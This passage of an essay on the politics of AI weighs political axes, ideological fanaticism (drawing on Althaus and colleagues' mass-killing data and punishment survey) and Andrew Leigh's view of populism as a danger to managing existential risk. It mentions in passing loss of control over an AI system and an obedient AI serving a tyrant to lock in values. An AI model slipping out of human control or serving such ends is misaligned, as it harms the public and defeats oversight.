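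Conservatives who distrust AI face a similar difficulty within their own party. The American Conservative notes that they worry about workers losing their jobs but are often vague about a remedy, because labour is an awkward subject for Republicans. Sanders doesn't have this problem, but the left is also divided over labour. Gage points out that building unions want the construction jobs from data centres, while two teachers' unions fund a group that campaigns against candidates backed by the industry.

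Three of Gage's six camps still fall on the left or right. The "Tech Right" and "MAGA Populists" are on the right, as their names indicate, and Gage describes the AI Populists as the progressive movement's "accountability wing".

The new axes also have few voters at one end. A poll released with the superintelligence statement found that only 5 per cent of American adults favoured unregulated development of advanced AI, while 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute behind the statement also funds Transformer's publisher, so the result would be more convincing if another poll repeated it. Left and right have lasted partly because each can win elections, but a party that campaigned for unregulated AI development would start with very few supporters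 if the poll is even roughly right.

### Fanaticism

Some writers think any axis of this kind is a distraction, because what a person believes matters less than how they believe it. Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, name three traits that together make a fanatic:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them";
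- willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

They prefer "fanaticism" to "extremism" because "extremism" suggests a fringe, and the worst fanatics have run governments. Unpopular or radical opinions do not by themselves make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, built coalitions and refused to use violence. By the same test, a person could support a drastic policy such as a permanent ban on superintelligence without being a fanatic.

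Their evidence is a count of episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. They find 116, with 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these, and they judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to geopolitical competition and greed. The fanatics included Nazis, communists and the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah in nineteenth-century China, so fanaticism is not confined to the left or the right.

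Fanaticism could raise existential risk. Fanatics find it hard to compromise, which makes war more likely. Like a party that would rather see the world end than its rival win, they would accept no bargain. They would also want their values to be permanent, and advanced AI might make that possible. Althaus and colleagues point out that an AI that obeyed Stalin would be a disaster even though it was under human control.

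They also surveyed 1,084 people about punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, that the evil should suffer there for ever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent agreed with all three claims. If the sample was split evenly among these six countries, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 points or more. Agreeing with these claims in a survey is also very different from acting on them. But it would be alarming if even a small fraction of the people who gave these answers controlled a very powerful technology.

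One weak point in the essay's historical case is that Althaus and colleagues themselves decided which killings were fanatical, and the category can be stretched. In 1965–66, anti-communist forces in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments that considered themselves liberal. One can reasonably call this fanatical anti-communism. But if every atrocity by a moderate government is classed as a lapse into fanaticism, no atrocity could count against the theory. Althaus and colleagues concede that many of their classifications are debatable, though they think the main finding would hold if they had classified cases differently.

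The count also leaves out accidental famines and pandemics, because the authors are interested in what people would do on purpose with much greater power. That makes it a poor guide to accidents. Tolerant, self-doubting scientists could release a pathogen or lose control of an AI system without any of the three traits being involved.

Fanaticism also explains little about the eight actors' positions. None of them argues for violence to get their way on AI, so fanaticism cannot explain why Andreessen opposes slowing AI down and Sanders wants a ban. Some of them do use the language of good and evil. Bannon calls the heads of the AI companies the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", and Thiel sees campaigners for AI safety as unwitting helpers of the Antichrist. The concept of fanaticism may help identify who should never control a superintelligence, but Congress is arguing over whether anyone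 should build one.

### Populism

Andrew Leigh, a Labor member of the Australian parliament, blames populism, a milder and much more common attitude. In an article for the Lowy Institute based on his book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, he defines populism as the belief that politics is a conflict between a pure people and a vile elite. He calls it a "cross-cutting danger" because populists distrust the experts and international institutions needed to manage every existential risk. His examples are the response to Covid-19 and Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement. He predicts that an international agreement on AI safety will probably be impossible if populists are in charge.

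Leigh says that the number of populist leaders in office has quintupled since 1990 and that most of them are on the right. His argument is therefore less neutral between left and right than it first appears. His remedies, which include well-paid jobs in places that technology has hurt and affordable education for everyone, are also less neutral than they first appear. A conservative could share his worry about populism but prefer to address it by lowering immigration.

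AI has also complicated his argument. In 2026 much of the pressure for limits on AI came from people who fit his definition. Sanders attacks oligarchs, and Bannon told the Pro-Human Assembly that the industry's leaders have money and power but not the public's trust. The elite they distrust includes the people building the dangerous technology, many of whom say it could end in catastrophe. Distrust of experts is a handicap in a pandemic, when the experts are trying to stop the danger, but it may be less of a handicap when some of the experts are creating the danger.

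Leigh's prediction about treaties is better supported, but only for some populists. Bannon's plan to isolate China fits it well, but Sanders, who is just as hostile to the elite, wants to negotiate with China. The difference between them is nationalism, which in the United States is currently found mostly on the right.
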